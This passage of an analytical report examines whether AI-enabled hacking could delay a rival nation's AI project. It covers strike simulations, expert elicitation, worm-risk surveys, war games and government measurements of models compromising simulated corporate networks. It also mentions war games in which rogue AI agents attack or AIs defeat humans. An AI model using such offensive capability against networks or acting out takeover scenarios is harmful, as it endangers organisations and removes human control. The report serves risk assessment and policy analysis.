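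Striking both keeps the delay large for longer but does not raise its peak much. In the most destructive scenario, the attacker also destroys 90% of all new computing power every month. This is far more effective, but it amounts to an open-ended bombing campaign against a nuclear power.

Overall, the model suggests a delay of roughly one to five years. When the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is no more than three years in any scenario. By then AI is doing much of the research, and methods improve so quickly that the victim can manage with far fewer computers. The last year is also when a government is most likely to have convincing evidence that it should act.

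### Pooling the survivors

The victim can also use its remaining computers better. Before an attack, many companies share a country's computing power, and even the leading company uses much of its own to serve customers (initially 37% in the model). After an attack, the government could take over the surviving computers and give them to the leading project for research alone. The model assumes the government hands over 90% of them.

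A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. A country has 100 units of computing power, and its leading company owns 25 of them. The company uses 37% of its units to serve customers, which leaves about 16 for research. An attacker then destroys 80 of the country's 100 units. If the government gives the company 90% of the remaining 20 for research, it has 18 units, more than it used for research before the attack. If the attacker destroys 90 units instead, the same 90% share gives the company 9, a little over half of what it had for research before.

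In the model, pooling almost cancels the delay from a combined strike on data centres and chip factories. If only the factories are attacked, pooling can leave the leading project better off than it would have been without the attack. A blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, could speed up American AI in this way if it frightened the US government into taking over the industry.

The result depends on the assumptions that the government acts at once, that different companies' computers work well together, and that the victim keeps building data centres on the original schedule. The model's author concedes that private investors would hesitate to pay for buildings that an enemy has just shown it can destroy, so the government might have to cover the cost. If it did not, the delay would be longer than estimated.

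### What the strike model implies for hacking

The strike model takes its computing forecast from Dean and its software progress forecast from the AI Futures Project, so it is not an independent check on the *AI 2027* forecast. If software improves more slowly than forecast, lost computers will be harder to make up for and the delays will probably be longer.

It also gives no estimate for cyberattacks, which appear only in the author's account of how a conflict might build up. In that account, some early Chinese attacks succeed, but each one uses up a previously unknown flaw, and American companies isolate their most important computers after a few serious incidents. The author says nobody knows how efficiently attacks short of physical strikes would deter a rival, and hopes others will study the question.

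The figure of one to five years is therefore a poor guide to what hackers could do. Malware usually leaves the chips intact, and a company can restart them within days or weeks. Hackers who can only disable computers should cause less delay than an attack that destroys most of them, and the victim can pool its resources in either case. But the model assumes that surviving computers give correct results and that nobody has lost earlier discoveries. A hacker who corrupts experiments could make a company waste time on every computer it owns, and pooling would not help if the fault was in shared code or data.

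A hacking campaign could also continue for longer than a bombing campaign, because it is less likely to start a war. It would have to slow research by a third for three years to cause a one-year delay, the low end of the model's range. The specialists in the 2025 poll thought that a similar slowdown lasting only three months would take a hacking lead of about 23 to 1. The estimates below can't be used to check that ratio, because none of them includes the hacking ability of the attacker's AI as a variable.

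| Who | Kind of attack | What they estimate | Answer | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama administration officials | Stuxnet | Delay to Iran's nuclear programme | 18 to 24 months | Unpublished internal assessment |
| Institute for Science and International Security | Stuxnet | Centrifuges destroyed | Over 1,000 | Technical analysis of the damage |
| Lindsay | Stuxnet | Effect on enrichment | A temporary slowdown at best | Case study |
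| Barzashka | Stuxnet | Effect on Iran's nuclear potential | Possibly a net gain for Iran | Inspection data |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Hacking, insiders, physical attacks | Difficulty of disabling a rival's AI project | Relatively easy, with no length of delay | Strategic argument |
| Hendrycks and Khoja | Blocked supply chains | How long states could withhold AI hardware | Months or years | Strategic argument |
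| MIRI | Espionage, hacking, missile strikes | Effect on AI progress | Slower, but never halted | Tabletop exercises and argument |
| Delaney | Anything from hacking to nuclear weapons | Chance that a threatened China delays American AI by at least six months | 42%, or 25% if the United States must also back down | Personal judgment, multiplied |
| The 2026 strike model | Destruction of computers and chip factories | Delay to superintelligence | 1 to 5 years, and at most 3 for an attack in the last year | Simulation |

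## How such judgments are elicited, and how far to trust them

Nobody can test the ratio of 23 to 1 by experiment, so for now a better figure would have to come from specialists again. Regulators who estimate the risk of a nuclear accident also lack data, so they use expert elicitation, a structured way of getting numerical judgments from specialists. It can reduce the errors that come from misread questions, overconfidence, deference to senior colleagues and careless averaging, but it can't give the specialists knowledge they lack.

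### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model

RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. An organiser asks every expert the same question, and they answer separately, giving reasons. The organiser circulates the answers and reasons without names, and everyone answers again. After two or more rounds, the organiser reports the median answer and the spread. Anonymity lets junior engineers disagree with famous ones and lets anyone change their mind without embarrassment. In the study Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a given amount, a question similar to the poll's.

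The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a version of Delphi in which the experts talk to each other. Each expert studies the material and privately writes down a first estimate. The group then looks at everyone's estimates and discusses them with a moderator. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and that the experts don't have to agree. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the organiser combines these mathematically.

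Experts using IDEA give four numbers instead of one, to reduce overconfidence. In the version that *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes, these are a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between those two.

Experts choose their own confidence levels, so the organiser has to rescale their ranges to a common level before comparing them. The usual formula stretches the distance from the best guess to each end in proportion to the confidence level. Suppose an expert's best guess for the required lead ratio is 20, with a range of 8 to 50 and 50% confidence. Rescaling to 90% confidence multiplies both distances by 1.8, which gives a range of −1.6 to 74, but a lead ratio can't be negative. Measuring the distances in doublings before multiplying them by 1.8 gives a range of about 4 to 104, which is at least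 possible.

Delphi and IDEA normally give every expert an equal say. The classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed, gives more weight to experts who do well on a test:

1. For every quantity, each expert gives a middle value and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time.
2. Some of the questions are test questions, whose answers the organiser already knows or soon will.
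3. The organiser scores each expert on how often the true answers fell where the expert's ranges implied, and on how narrow the ranges were.
4. The two scores multiplied together give the expert's weight, and experts whose accuracy is too poor get no weight at all. The result for the real question is a weighted mix of everyone's probabilities.

Testing experts on questions with known answers guards against those who are confident and wrong. If an expert gives 90% ranges for ten such questions, about one true answer should fall outside them. If five do, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, since someone with accurate ranges would miss five or more only about once in 600 tests.

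It is hard to find test questions that measure the right skill. An expert may know how long companies take to repair flaws and still have no idea what an AI with 23 times its rival's hacking horizon could do. Cooke's method would then give more weight to experts who judge uncertainty well in general, which is useful but doesn't show that they know the subject.

### Averaging ratios

Suppose nine specialists estimate the lead ratio an attacker needs, and their answers are 3, 5, 10, 10, 20, 30, 50, 100 and 300. The median is 20, the geometric mean is about 22 and the arithmetic mean is about 59. If horizons double every four months, the geometric and arithmetic means differ by nearly six months of lead.

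The arithmetic mean is a poor choice because it depends on whether the organiser asks for a ratio or its inverse. Suppose the nine people hold the same views but state the rival's horizon as a fraction of the attacker's, so that 10 becomes 0.1. The average fraction is 0.094, which corresponds to a ratio of about 11, whereas the mean of the original ratios is 59. The median and the geometric mean give the same answer either way.

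| Summary of the nine invented answers | As given | If the largest answer were 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 20 | 20 |
| Geometric mean | 22 | 29 |
| Arithmetic mean | 59 | 359 |

The median can also include a tenth specialist who thinks no lead would be enough. The organiser counts that answer as higher than all the others, and the median moves to somewhere between 20 and 30.

Any single figure, such as 22, hides most of what the nine people said. Four of them think a tenfold lead is enough, seven (including those four) think a fiftyfold lead is, and one thinks it would take a 300-fold lead. Listing all nine answers shows readers that the group disagrees by two orders of magnitude.

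### What happened when people tried this on cyber questions

Some of the most expensive cyberattacks in history used computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study for the research organisation GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) asked how much the risk from worms would increase if AI helped more people write "elite exploits". These are attacks on widely used software that spread without anyone clicking on anything and give the attacker extensive control. They assumed that, with the AI's help, a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers could develop such an exploit in three months of full-time work.

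Halstead and Righetti broke the risk into parts. They sorted attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states, and estimated for each class the chance that it could launch a destructive worm within a year and the chance that it would want to. Multiplying the two gives the class's chance of attacking, *p*. The chance that at least one class attacks is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅),

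and multiplying this by the damage from an attack gives the expected damage. For example, if each class had a 5% chance of attacking and an attack cost $10 billion, the overall chance would be about 23% and the expected damage about $2.3 billion.

They then worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey specialists. They invited 33 people, tested the wording twice on small groups, and sent out a 16-page briefing that left out their own estimates to avoid influencing anyone. In the first wave, in July and August 2025, eight cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) replied. In the second, the following winter, all 13 superforecasters answered again but only four experts did.

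Under the risk model, the AI would add roughly $1–10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first big worm. When the respondents estimated the overall risk directly, their median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The dollar figures aren't directly comparable, because the model counts only the first attack, but both methods show a large increase.

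The respondents broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed strongly about the factors behind it, especially how willing states are to attack and how capable mid-level attackers are. Their agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because one person can multiply a high willingness by a low capability, another can do the reverse, and both can arrive at the same wrong answer. Estimating the factors separately at least exposes this disagreement, whereas respondents to the sabotage poll gave only an overall estimate.

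Murray and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, ran a pilot closer to the poll's unit. They used five Cybench problems, with first solve times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each problem, experts assumed it was the hardest an AI could solve, and estimated the chance that criminals with that AI would succeed in creating malware to attack a large company. The organisers put the chance without AI at 25%. The experts estimated 30–35% with the AI models of the time, and 40–65% with an AI that could solve the hardest problems.

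Murray and colleagues followed the IDEA protocol, but quickly. For each problem, experts had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss and two and a half to revise. Nine of the 20 people invited attended. Two left halfway through, and the organisers later excluded two others who had misunderstood the question, so the estimates for the harder problems come from five people.

Those five split according to which discussion group they were in. The figures below are for the fourth problem, which has a first solve time of about four hours.

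| Group | Estimates before discussion | Estimates after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| A (three people) | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| B (two people) | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

The five final answers average 48%, a figure nobody in either group believed. Group A thought that an AI able to solve such problems would greatly help criminals who lack technical skill. Group B thought that competition problems are tidy puzzles and therefore weak evidence about messy real operations. Discussion made each group more unanimous but didn't bring the two closer together, so anyone who had seen only one group would have been far too confident in its answer.

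Discussion also did some good, because it let experts revise answers that a one-time poll would have kept. On the first problem, which hardly anyone thought would help an attacker, one expert lowered an estimate from 75% to 30% after talking to the others.

The experts in the pilot wanted to know how strong the target's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve the problem every time or only once. These details also matter when estimating how far sabotage could slow a rival's AI research. Some experts also felt that taking the problems in order of difficulty had nudged them to raise their estimate each time.

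Even good expert estimates have to be matched to real AI systems. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which solved 55% (about 20) of the 37 Cybench problems that its developer ran. The study ranks its full list of 42 problems by first solve time and assumes that the model can solve the easiest 48%, which appears to count the five untested problems as failures. It then uses the experts' estimate for a problem at that point in the ranking. If the model actually solved a different mix of easy and hard problems, the estimate will be off, even if the experts made it carefully.

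### How well experts have predicted AI

Experts have mostly underestimated how capable AI would become and how soon. Halstead and Righetti's median expert predicted that AI would reach the elite-exploit threshold in 2031, and the median superforecaster predicted 2029. Both groups answered before Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was much better at writing exploits than earlier models. Halstead and Righetti don't think any publicly available model has met their threshold yet, but they find it hard to rule out that a Mythos-level model without safeguards would, and they call both forecasts conservative. Forecasters also underestimated progress on Cybench in 2025. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its own panel is substantially underestimating progress.

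An expert who predicts dates that are too late may still estimate ratios correctly. Someone could expect good AI hackers in 2035, see them arrive in 2027, and still have judged correctly how much damage a tenfold lead does once both sides have them. The specialists' record counts against using their views on when AI companies will be secure or when AI will reach a hacking horizon of a day. For the ratio, the record mostly shows that these experts haven't had good intuitions about unfamiliar AI, and it doesn't indicate whether 23 is too high or too low.

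Forecasts about the effects of AI are much harder to score than forecasts of test results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a survey, closed on 10 June 2026, in which the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count because the models were already out, but it would have counted if the question had been worded slightly differently.

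The same survey asked about cybercrime under two assumptions about AI. The median expert expected losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress through 2030 is slow, and to $70 billion if it is rapid. This format is sensible for the sabotage question because it varies one thing and holds everything else fixed. But the world will follow at most one of the two paths, so nobody can check the estimated difference between them, and a poll about lead ratios would have the same problem.

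### War games

War games, or tabletop exercises, are another possible source of evidence. The AI Futures Project has run its war game more than 30 times, with 8 to 14 players for about four hours each time. The game begins in the scenario's April 2027, after China has stolen the American model. According to the project's *About Us* page, no two games go the same way, but "There are always cyberattacks". Taiwan sometimes gets invaded, and a few games have ended in a world war.

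Cyberattacks in 30 games out of 30 would put the chance of a real cyberattack at 90% or more only if each game were an independent sample of the real future. The games aren't, because every one starts after a major theft, with both countries in a tight race, so the players begin with a motive and an obvious grievance. Attacking is also easy for a player, who doesn't have to spend years getting into a network or explain a failed operation to a president.

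In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes an exercise in which much is settled before the players make any choices. AI improves at the pace of *AI 2027*, whatever the players do to train it, and each half-hour round covers a few months. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. He points out that he isn't a superintelligence and that a real one would probably make better plans. The same problem affects sabotage, since nobody at the table knows what an AI with a fiftyfold lead would find to exploit in a data centre.

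Changing a game's set-up can reverse its outcome. One person who played two versions saw humans win easily when a cautious American government led an international pause, but the AIs win easily when the cautious government was China's. Counting wins across such games would therefore mainly measure which versions the organisers chose to run.

In Intelligence Rising, an older exercise, players act as the United States, China and AI developers such as Microsoft and Baidu while they compete to build very powerful AI. Its facilitators ran 43 games over about four years, for a total of almost 200 hours of play. Cybersecurity was a recurring theme, as it is in the AI Futures exercise. This overlap between quite different games is useful evidence of what people try, but not of how many weeks their hacking would delay a real laboratory.

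*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which players act as the US president's senior security advisers and respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such an exercise can reveal what officials would argue about and which options they would overlook, but not how likely the attack is, because every run assumes that it happens.

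The AI Futures games and *AI 2027* also influenced each other, since more than a dozen earlier exercises informed the scenario. War games are more useful for supplying an elicitation with possibilities that a specialist answering alone in ten minutes might not think of, such as a victim shutting down its own models or retaliating with missiles.

### A better sabotage question

A new version of the poll question could use most of these lessons. It would start by fixing what the original left open.

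| Item | Value in the new question |
|---|---|
| Target | One national AI project at a single site, with security at SL4 |
| Target's AI | A hacking horizon of 24 hours |
| Attacker | 1,000 people and $1 billion, using hacking only, with no insider in place |
| AI resources | Both sides can run equally many copies of their AI |
| Duration | 90 days from the first attempt to break in, after six months of planning |
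| Delay | Calendar days the project has lost by day 90, including any stoppages and security measures it imposes on itself |

SL4 security should withstand an operation by about 100 specialists with a year and $10 million. The attacker's budget is generous but realistic, since Halstead and Righetti report that the head of the CIA at the time put the total cost of the Stuxnet operation at $1–2 billion. The definition of delay also needs an example so that everyone measures it the same way. If the project on day 90 is only where it would otherwise have been on day 70, it has lost 20 days.

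The experts would then consider lead ratios of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, in random order to avoid the upward drift that Murray's participants noticed. For each ratio, they would give their lowest, highest and best estimates of the days lost, their confidence in that range, and the probability that the loss is at least 30 days. They would then repeat this for a target at SL5. The list includes a ratio of 1 because a top intelligence agency might do considerable damage with no AI advantage, and only the damage beyond that is due to the lead.

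With invented answers, the median probabilities of a loss of at least 30 days might look like this:

| Lead ratio | Target at SL4 | Target at SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 3 | 9% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 5% |
| 30 | 35% | 10% |
| 100 | 55% | 18% |

In the SL4 column, an attacker needs a lead of about 16 for a one-in-four chance of success and about 74 for an even chance. Both figures are interpolated between rows, treating each doubling of the lead as an equal step. No ratio on the list gives an even chance against SL5. A specialist who thinks sabotage is hopeless can express that view by entering low numbers in every row.

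The questionnaire also needs ten or more questions with checkable answers. Some could come from published records, such as the number of unplanned interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training run, provided the experts haven't read the paper. Others could resolve within a year or so, such as the losses from cybercrime that the FBI reports for 2026. The most relevant questions would need an experiment. A company could let a test team plant 20 faults in an isolated copy of its training system, and the experts would predict how many its engineers find within a week and how much computing time they waste before finding them. These predictions would test knowledge that a specialist in break-ins is likely to lack.

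A panel of 24 people would be manageable, with eight security specialists, eight engineers who run large training systems, and eight superforecasters. They would answer privately, discuss the question in mixed groups of four, read every group's reasons, and answer again. Reading other groups' reasons matters because Murray's two groups each settled on a view that the other never had to answer. The organisers would publish the medians and every final answer, without names, and show whether weighting people by their test scores changes the result.

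At the pilot's pace of 15 minutes per estimate, the ten combinations of lead and security would take two and a half hours, plus time for the test questions. GovAI paid its participants an average of about $700, so 24 people would cost roughly $17,000. The fault-planting experiment would take most of the effort. It would be worth doing even without the poll because it would directly measure how long hidden sabotage remains in a real training system.

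## How today's cyber lead compares with the estimated requirement

In tests during 2026, the best openly available Chinese models hacked about as well as American models released four to seven months earlier. At the pace at which hacking ability was growing early in the year, that gap amounts to a lead of 2 or 3 to 1, while the specialists' answer of 23 to 1 would require being about 21 months ahead. The real American lead may be larger, because in the spring the best American models became too capable for the usual tests to measure, and they have improved considerably since.

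### How fast hacking ability is growing

The most useful series of measurements comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests new models before their release. It gives them small, self-contained tasks, such as taking a program apart to find a weakness. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates of expert time for the rest. It then calculates the task length, in human expert time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in autumn 2025, that was 16 minutes.

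In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI couldn't tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

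AISI's tasks are too easy to settle the question. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, which puts a lower limit on its ability but no upper one. It had a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task, which AISI keeps low so that it can compare models over time. Without the cap, the success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

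Two other measurements give similar rates. AISI derives a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's tests of software engineering. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models on 291 hacking tasks with the help of ten security professionals. Like Dean, it used a 50% success rate, and it found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

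### Attacks on whole networks

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI has to carry out an attack from beginning to end. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. The AI starts with access to the network, which nobody defends.

AISI reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts.

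In December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much harder range that is closer to what a saboteur of AI research would face. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with a separate research network behind several modern protections. The designers didn't plant a way in, and the AI has to gain administrative control of that network's Windows systems without being told how.

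OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in all 11 runs it completed. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, succeeded in all 12, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would pass the test.

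GPT-6 Astra always broke in, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, though only about two months separate them. This is another reason to doubt that the required ratio is fixed, since even a small lead can be decisive when a target's defences are strong enough to stop one AI but not the other.

The test was easier than a real operation in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main ones:

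- Automated software protected the machines, but no security team was watching or responding.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal servers from the start, though without passwords.
- AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation.
- The systems lacked the latest security updates.

AISI also counts the lack of cloud services as unrealistic, since most companies now depend on them. That matters less here, because an isolated AI project might well avoid outside cloud services too. The lack of a security team is a bigger limitation, because a saboteur who wants to spoil three months of research has to stay hidden after getting in, while Zero Energy ends once the AI has the administrator's credentials.

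The evidence on staying hidden is less impressive. The security testing company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

### Is AI 2027's forecast on schedule?

In Dean's forecast, the hacking horizon of the best American AI doubles every 4.6 months during 2026, which is almost exactly AISI's February estimate.

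| Dean's forecast | Closest measurement |
|---|---|
| December 2025: 80% on Cybench | Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved all 35 problems that Anthropic could run |
| December 2025: 50-minute horizon | About three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, in one expert's time (Lyptus) |
| December 2026: 100% on Cybench | Reached about ten months early, leaving out the five problems Anthropic couldn't run |
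| December 2026: five-hour horizon | No direct measurement |

The three-hour figure can't be compared directly with Dean's curve, because Lyptus measures the time of human experts working alone, while Dean uses a team of five. A job that takes one expert three hours would take five people between 36 minutes, if they could divide it perfectly, and three hours, if they couldn't divide it at all. Dean's curve reaches 67 minutes in February 2026, which is within that range, so the three-hour figure may not be ahead of schedule.

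Results on "The Last Ones" support the same conclusion. By May, Mythos Preview could finish this 20-hour attack more than half the time. A team of five might need 4 to 20 hours for it, but Dean divides by five when a task is sure to have a solution, and this cyber range contains a planted route. That gives 48 minutes to four hours, which includes the hour and three quarters on his curve for May.

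So the forecast was about right in the first half of the year, as far as anyone can tell with such wide margins, but it now looks too low, if anything. Nobody has published a human completion time for Zero Energy. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design without finding a complete route to the target. The reviewers would probably have found a route that a top team could complete in five hours, but they missed the router mistake, which made the job easier.

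### The gap between American and Chinese models

Most tests of Chinese models use open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put two of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind the best closed models. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

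The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar answer in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It judged the model about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, on 16 July. It reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). That is one step further than Opus 4.6, so Kimi K3 was about five months behind on this range.

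| Chinese model | Test | American model for comparison | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | "The Last Ones" | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| Kimi K3 | "The Last Ones" | Slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6 | About 5 |

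One result, DeepSeek's on "The Last Ones", falls outside AISI's headline estimate of four to seven months. AISI has few cyber ranges, so it treats them as weaker evidence than its short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls on a range because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track during a long task.

The gap in hacking seems smaller than the gap in general ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an overall lag of eight months for DeepSeek's model. An estimate of the hacking lead based on the general gap may therefore be too high.

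Kimi K3's five-month lag still left it far behind the best American models of its own time. They averaged 28.5 steps on "The Last Ones" and completed it in six or seven attempts out of ten, while Kimi K3 completed it once. In another test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best models gained the ability to run any code in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

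Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* is a little more favourable to the Chinese model. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios, a few months after closed models first did. It made progress on finding new flaws in real products, but none of its attempts led to a confirmed attack.

### Converting months into a ratio

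With steady doubling, a lag converts into a lead ratio as follows:

lead ratio = 2^(time lead / doubling time).

At 4.7 months per doubling, a four-month lead gives a ratio of 1.8 and a seven-month lead gives 2.8. The table repeats the calculation for other doubling times and shows the lead needed to reach the poll's figure of 23.2 or either end of the 10-to-50 range Dean drew from it.

| Doubling time | Ratio from a lag of 4–7 months | Lead needed for 10× | Lead needed for 23.2× | Lead needed for 50× |
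|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.0–3.4 | 13 months | 18 months | 23 months |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 1.8–2.8 | 16 months | 21 months | 27 months |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus) | 1.6–2.3 | 19 months | 26 months | 32 months |
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 1.4–1.8 | 27 months | 36 months | 45 months |

At AISI's February rate, the measured lead is 8 to 13 times too small. The United States would meet the requirement in December 2026 only if China's best AI were then no better than America's was in about March 2025. Even the low end of Dean's range requires a lead at least twice as long as the measured one.

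The measured ratio agrees well with Dean's 2.5 for December 2026, when he expected sabotage to slow DeepCent by only 2%.

A lag of four to seven months would meet the estimated requirement only if horizons doubled every four to seven weeks. None of the published doubling times is nearly that short. The latest American models have improved quickly, but a result like Zero Energy's, in which one model always fails and the next always succeeds, can't be converted into a doubling time.

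### Why the real ratio could be different

The biggest weakness in this calculation is the doubling time. Most of the American improvement that put GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 behind came after February, when it was faster than AISI's trend. If American horizons had doubled every two months since then, Kimi K3's five-month lag would mean a ratio of 5.7.

The lag is also shortest on the day a new Chinese model comes out, and it grows until the next one. The comparison with Kimi K3 predates GPT-6 Astra. AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would repeat the jump closed ones had made in the spring. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open-weight models to reach the Astra models' level during 2027, according to Diario TI. That would be 4 to 15 months after GPT-6 Astra's release, which is consistent with either a stable gap or a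 much wider one.

There is also little sign of a slowdown. AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026, but they were still too low, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as seeing "currently no evidence" that the acceleration will end.

The difference in units is a smaller problem. AISI requires 80% reliability and Dean requires 50%, but in November 2025 AISI found the same doubling time at both levels, so the choice of level probably has little effect on a ratio.

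The difference between a team and a single expert could matter more. Five people may be no faster than one at a short puzzle but five times as fast in a long operation. In that case, a task that takes a team 23 times as long could take one expert up to 116 times as long. The requirement in one expert's time could then be as high as 116 to 1, or 32 months of progress at AISI's February rate.

Spending more on each task can also substitute for a lead. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens per task instead of two million, its horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, a gain that would take ten months at the rate of progress Lyptus estimates. If the Americans could outspend the Chinese fivefold on every task, and the gain were typical, a twofold or threefold lead would become sixfold to tenfold. But Chinese models are cheaper to run. At list prices, AISI estimates that a long run on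 one of its ranges costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Governments may also have better AI than the public can see. If American agencies could use models three months before their release while China had only its open ones, the lag would be 7 to 10 months and the ratio 2.8 to 4.4. If instead China had secret models three months ahead of its open ones, the lag would shrink to between one and four months, and the ratio would be below 2. Reaching a ratio of 23 would take a very large secret lead.

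Finally, states attack with more than AI. In the RAND scale that Dean uses, the most capable states have infrastructure built over decades and expertise years ahead of anything public. They may also have stored exploits or an agent inside the target. As long as such a state's human experts are better than its AI, a threefold lead in AI may add little to what it can already do. AISI didn't measure how much the Astra models would help a skilled human attacker, so we can't tell from the Zero Energy results whether that is still the case.

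## When a cyber lead would decide the race

If AI hacking kept improving at its early 2026 pace, sabotage could at most help a leader stay ahead. It could give the leader an overwhelming advantage only if AI improved several times faster. Even then, the leader would have to strike before the rival's defences were ready, keep its own models from being stolen, avoid a war, and counter the rival's nuclear weapons.

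### What "decisive" means

In the weakest sense, a lead is decisive if the leader is still ahead when it reaches the goal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use this sense in *Against racing to AGI*, where they define racing as trying above all to reach human-level AI before anyone else. But a lead of this kind decides the race only if getting there first is enough to win. Delaney doubts that it is, since reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically make the United States supreme. He thinks the size of the gap matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with AI that passes through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, even though no single step between levels would be enough.

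In a stronger sense, a lead decides the race if the rival can never close it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a point beyond which the leader can hold or widen its lead indefinitely. It cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on turning a temporary lead into a "durable advantage", and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of months could be decisive if AI improves explosively. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) objects that people who argue this way simply assume a temporary lead will become permanent. It notes that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025.

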